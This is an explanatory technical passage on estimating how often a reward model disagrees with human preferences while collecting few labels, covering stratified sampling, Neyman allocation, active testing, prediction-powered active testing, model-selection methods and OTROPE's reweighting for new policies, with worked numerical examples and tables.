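Suppose a pool contains 1,000 pairs of answers, and a rough screening rule marks 50 of them as suspicious. The reward model disagrees with people on 40% of the suspicious pairs and 2% of the other 950. That makes 20 + 19 = 39 disagreements, a true rate of 3.9%. The developer doesn't know this and can collect human labels for only 100 pairs.

If the developer labels all 50 suspicious pairs and 50 ordinary ones drawn at random, people will disagree with the reward model on about 20 + 1 = 21 of them. The raw rate is 21%, more than five times the true one. Weighting each group by its share of the pool corrects this:

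0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%

The table compares three ways to allocate the 100 labels. The standard error shows how far the weighted estimate typically falls from the true rate.

| Labels | Disagreements found, on average | Raw rate | Weighted estimate, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 drawn from the whole pool | 3.9 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 1.8 points |
| 50 suspicious, 50 ordinary | 21 | 21% | 3.9% | 1.8 points |
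| 16 suspicious, 84 ordinary | 8.1 | 8.1% | 3.9% | 1.5 points |

The equal split finds five times as many disagreements as random sampling and estimates the rate about equally well. The extra disagreements don't make the estimate more precise, because each of the 50 ordinary labels stands for 19 pairs, so one more disagreement among them raises the estimate by 1.9 percentage points. In about 35% of samples, the ordinary labels include no disagreements and the estimate is 2.0%.

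The split in the last row follows Neyman allocation, a classical rule that gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. It produces the most precise estimate but finds fewer disagreements than the equal split, so the developer has to decide whether precision or finding disagreements matters more.

For a pool of N items divided into groups of size N_h, the general formula is

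estimate = (1/N) × Σ N_h × (rate among the labelled items in group h)

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that this estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, for any grouping and any split of the labels, as long as the developer draws at random within each group and labels at least one item from every group. A poor screening rule therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

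### Active testing

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) uses a second model, the surrogate, to predict the missing labels. At each step, a program draws one item at random, with a probability q proportional to the surrogate's estimate of the tested model's error on that item. When checking a reward model, this estimate would be the surrogate's probability that a person will disagree with the reward model about the pair. The program can retrain the surrogate after each label.

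The estimate is a weighted average of the observed errors, called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth introduced in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021). With M labels from a pool of N items, the weight of the item drawn at step m is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

At step m, N − m + 1 items remain. If all of them are equally likely to be drawn, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. Suppose the pool has 1,000 items and the budget is 100 labels. On the first draw, an item with twice the uniform chance of being drawn gets a weight of 0.55, and one with a fifth of the uniform chance gets 4.6.

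Ideally, q would be proportional to the true error, but a developer doesn't know where the disagreements are before labelling. With this ideal q, each of the 39 disagreements in the example would have a 1/39 chance of being chosen, the other pairs would have no chance, and a single label with a weight of 39/1,000 would give exactly 3.9%.

A real surrogate makes mistakes, so every remaining item needs some chance of selection. If a pair has no chance, any disagreement between people and the reward model about it can never enter the estimate. Kossen and colleagues set the minimum at 0.2 times the uniform chance, which also keeps every weight at or below about 5.

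The active testing experiments used classifiers and regression models, not reward functions. For image classifiers on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. On the harder CIFAR-100, it needed about half as many.

For one classifier trained on only 250 images, selecting test images by the classifier's own uncertainty did worse than random sampling, while a simple random forest was the best surrogate. Kossen and colleagues explain that a different kind of model can detect mistakes that the tested model makes with confidence. For the same reason, a reward model's own confidence is likely to be a poor guide to which behaviours to label.

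They also found that a rule from active learning, which selects cases to label for training, worked less well for selecting test cases. The rule avoids cases where the answer is inherently noisy, because a model can learn little from them, but errors on those cases still count towards the score.

### Language models and unreliable surrogates

Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation needed by giving the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never retraining it. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model with 70 billion. Across four text-classification datasets, the estimation error was typically 32% lower than with random sampling.

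One combination of surrogate and tested model did badly, and Berrada and colleagues traced this to many wrong labels in the dataset. Human preferences contain mistakes too. If a person misjudges a pair on which the surrogate predicted little error, the mistake will probably get a large weight in the estimate.

Liu and colleagues found that weighting individual questions did not beat random sampling when language models wrote out full answers. Surrogate models often rated a question as easy when it was hard for the tested model, and the few such questions that were sampled got very large weights. The researchers therefore had the surrogate answer every question ten times and sorted the questions into five groups by how much the answers differed in meaning. They then sampled from each group using an approximate form of Neyman allocation, so a misjudged question had the same weight as the rest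 of its group.

This method saved 15–28% of the labels on four benchmarks with checkable answers. On one of them, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 random ones. Better allocation could add little to these modest savings. In a test on the same benchmark, the method reduced the squared error by 16% on average, and the best possible allocation for the same groups reduced it by 17%.

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, add cheap predictions for the whole pool, which a language-model judge could supply in a check of a reward model. They replace each observed error ℓ with

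ℓ − λ(ℓ̃ − R̃)

where ℓ̃ is the error according to the cheap prediction, R̃ is the average of ℓ̃ over the pool, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Since ℓ̃ − R̃ averages zero over the pool, inaccurate predictions cannot bias the estimate when λ is fixed in advance. If the predictions are good, the adjusted errors vary less and the estimate becomes more precise.

In tests on regression models and image classifiers with up to 500 labels, this method was generally more accurate than ordinary active testing and random sampling. On both image datasets, random sampling beat ordinary active testing, probably because the surrogate predicted the errors poorly.

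Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also prove how much a small chance of selection can cost. If every remaining item has a chance of at least β/N at each step, then

variance ≤ 1/(βM) × N/(N − M + 1) × (average squared adjusted error)

For ordinary active testing (λ = 0) on the pool of 1,000 pairs with 100 labels, this means the standard error is at most 2.1 points when β = 1, 4.7 points when β = 0.2 and 21 points when β = 0.01. These are worst cases, but they are a good reason not to let any pair's chance of being chosen become tiny.

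### Choosing a winner

A developer who only wants to know which of two reward functions is more accurate can ignore every pair of behaviours that both functions rank the same way, because the functions are either both right or both wrong about it. Suppose they differ on 100 of 1,000 pairs, and people agree with the first on 60 and with the second on 40. The first is then 2 percentage points more accurate across all 1,000 pairs. But those 100 labels don't show how accurate either function is, and they can't reveal a flaw the two share.

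*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to choosing the best of many language models. Its method, Select-LLM, estimates the probability that each model is the best. It selects the question on which the models most likely to be best give the most dissimilar answers for labelling, then uses the label to update the probabilities. In tests on 23 datasets with 156 models in total, it found the best model with 15–82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative method.

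The unweighted average on these questions does not estimate a model's accuracy on the whole dataset. Durmazkeser and colleagues tested language models against reference answers, not direct human preferences, so it is unclear how well the method would choose among reward functions when the judges are inconsistent.

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares algorithms for ranking agents that perform many tasks. In each round, an algorithm picks a task and two agents, receives their scores and updates its ranking. The comparison uses simulated data with 8 agents and 50 tasks, and recorded results for 8 agents in 57 Atari games.

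One of the algorithms, Nash averaging, treats evaluation as a contest in which the task picker tries to make the agents score badly. It concentrated on unrepresentative tasks, and its rankings were among the least accurate in both settings. The raw rate of 21% in the example has a similar problem, because it counts the hard cases as if they were typical. When the simulated tasks differed widely in how they ranked the agents, the best algorithm chose a small set of tasks that represented the others. Most algorithms picked tasks at random, so the study gives only limited evidence about adaptive selection. It also evaluates agents rather than the reward functions behind them.

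### Reweighting the pool for another policy

The weighted estimate of 3.9% describes the pool, but a trained policy may produce a different mix of answers. If half of its comparisons are suspicious, the error rate becomes 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%. The developer can calculate this from the existing labels, as long as the error rate within each group stays the same for the new policy.

Importance weighting does this for individual answers by weighting each one by its probability under the new policy (the target policy) divided by its probability in the pool. In the earlier example with answers A and B, the reward model overrates only B, which the trained policy writes 80% of the time, so the true error rate for this policy is 80%. The table shows what happens with 100 independent draws from pools with less and less of B.

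| Share of B in the pool | Weight of B | Chance that no draw is B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | Almost 0 | 8 points |
| 0.1 | 8 | Almost 0 | 24 points |
| 0.01 | 80 | 37% | 80 points |
| 0.001 | 800 | 90% | 253 points |
| 0 | None | 100% | Not defined |

When the share is 0.001, the estimate is usually 0%, but a sample with a single B gives 800%. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 keeps the estimate from exceeding 100%, but it is still 0% whenever the sample contains no B. If the pool contains no B, weighting can't help because there is no B label to weight, just as no coverage factor K is large enough for a transition that a test set leaves out.

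Long answers make the problem worse because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the target policy gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the old policy did, the weight is about 17,000. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.00004.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, avoid these ratios by comparing answers by meaning. OTROPE estimates how often people would prefer a target policy's answers to those of other models, using labelled answers from different policies. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings are close together. It then weights the labelled answers so that their distribution in this space is as close as possible to that of the target policy's answers. The estimate is

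average of ĝ over the target policy's answers + Σ w(g − ĝ)

where ĝ is a prediction from small language models acting as judges, g is the human label and w is the weight of a labelled answer. The second term uses the judges' mistakes on similar labelled answers to correct the first.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. In the version below, ĝ was the majority vote of five small models. Equal weighting applies the same correction but gives every labelled answer the same weight.

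| Target policy | True win rate | Error, importance weighting | Error, equal weighting | Error, OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (RewardBench 2) | 84.3% | 27.3 points | 12.2 points | 8.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human writers (RewardBench 2) | 87.0% | 26.3 points | 9.7 points | 6.6 points |
| GPT-4 (Chatbot Arena) | 75.5% | 41.4 points | 12.4 points | 2.9 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (Chatbot Arena) | 60.7% | 27.2 points | 10.8 points | 1.3 points |

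OTROPE had the smallest average error in every row, but an error of 8.8 points is too large to distinguish policies of similar quality. The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 1,400 labelled comparisons of answers from Llama and Qwen models, while the target policy had only 493 comparisons. Labelling those directly would have given the exact win rate with about a third as many labels, so the method makes sense mainly when the old labels already exist. Xiang and colleagues also treat the RewardBench 2 labels as human preferences, although programs and language models supplied many of them.

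The experiments evaluate policies, not reward functions, but the same formula could in principle estimate how often a reward model errs on a new policy's answers if g recorded whether a person disagreed with the reward model.

OTROPE also gets worse as the overlap shrinks. In a simulation with 1,000 labelled samples, Xiang and colleagues moved the target policy progressively further from the labelled data. At the smallest shift, the true value was about 4, and the average error was 0.9 for importance weighting and 0.2 for OTROPE. At the largest shift, the true value was about 11.5, and the average error was 11.5 for importance weighting and 6.2 for OTROPE. Nearly all the importance weights had shrunk to zero, so the importance-weighting estimate was close to zero in every run.

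The proof that OTROPE's estimate approaches the true value as the data grow assumes that the labelled answers cover the region of the embedding space where the target policy's answers lie, and that the judges make similar mistakes on nearby answers. The second assumption can fail when a bad answer differs from a good one by a single wrong figure, since the two may have almost the same embedding. If the target policy produces an answer unlike any labelled one, the program still matches it to the nearest labelled answers and returns an estimate. A developer could measure the distance from each new answer to its nearest labelled neighbour and have people judge the most distant ones.
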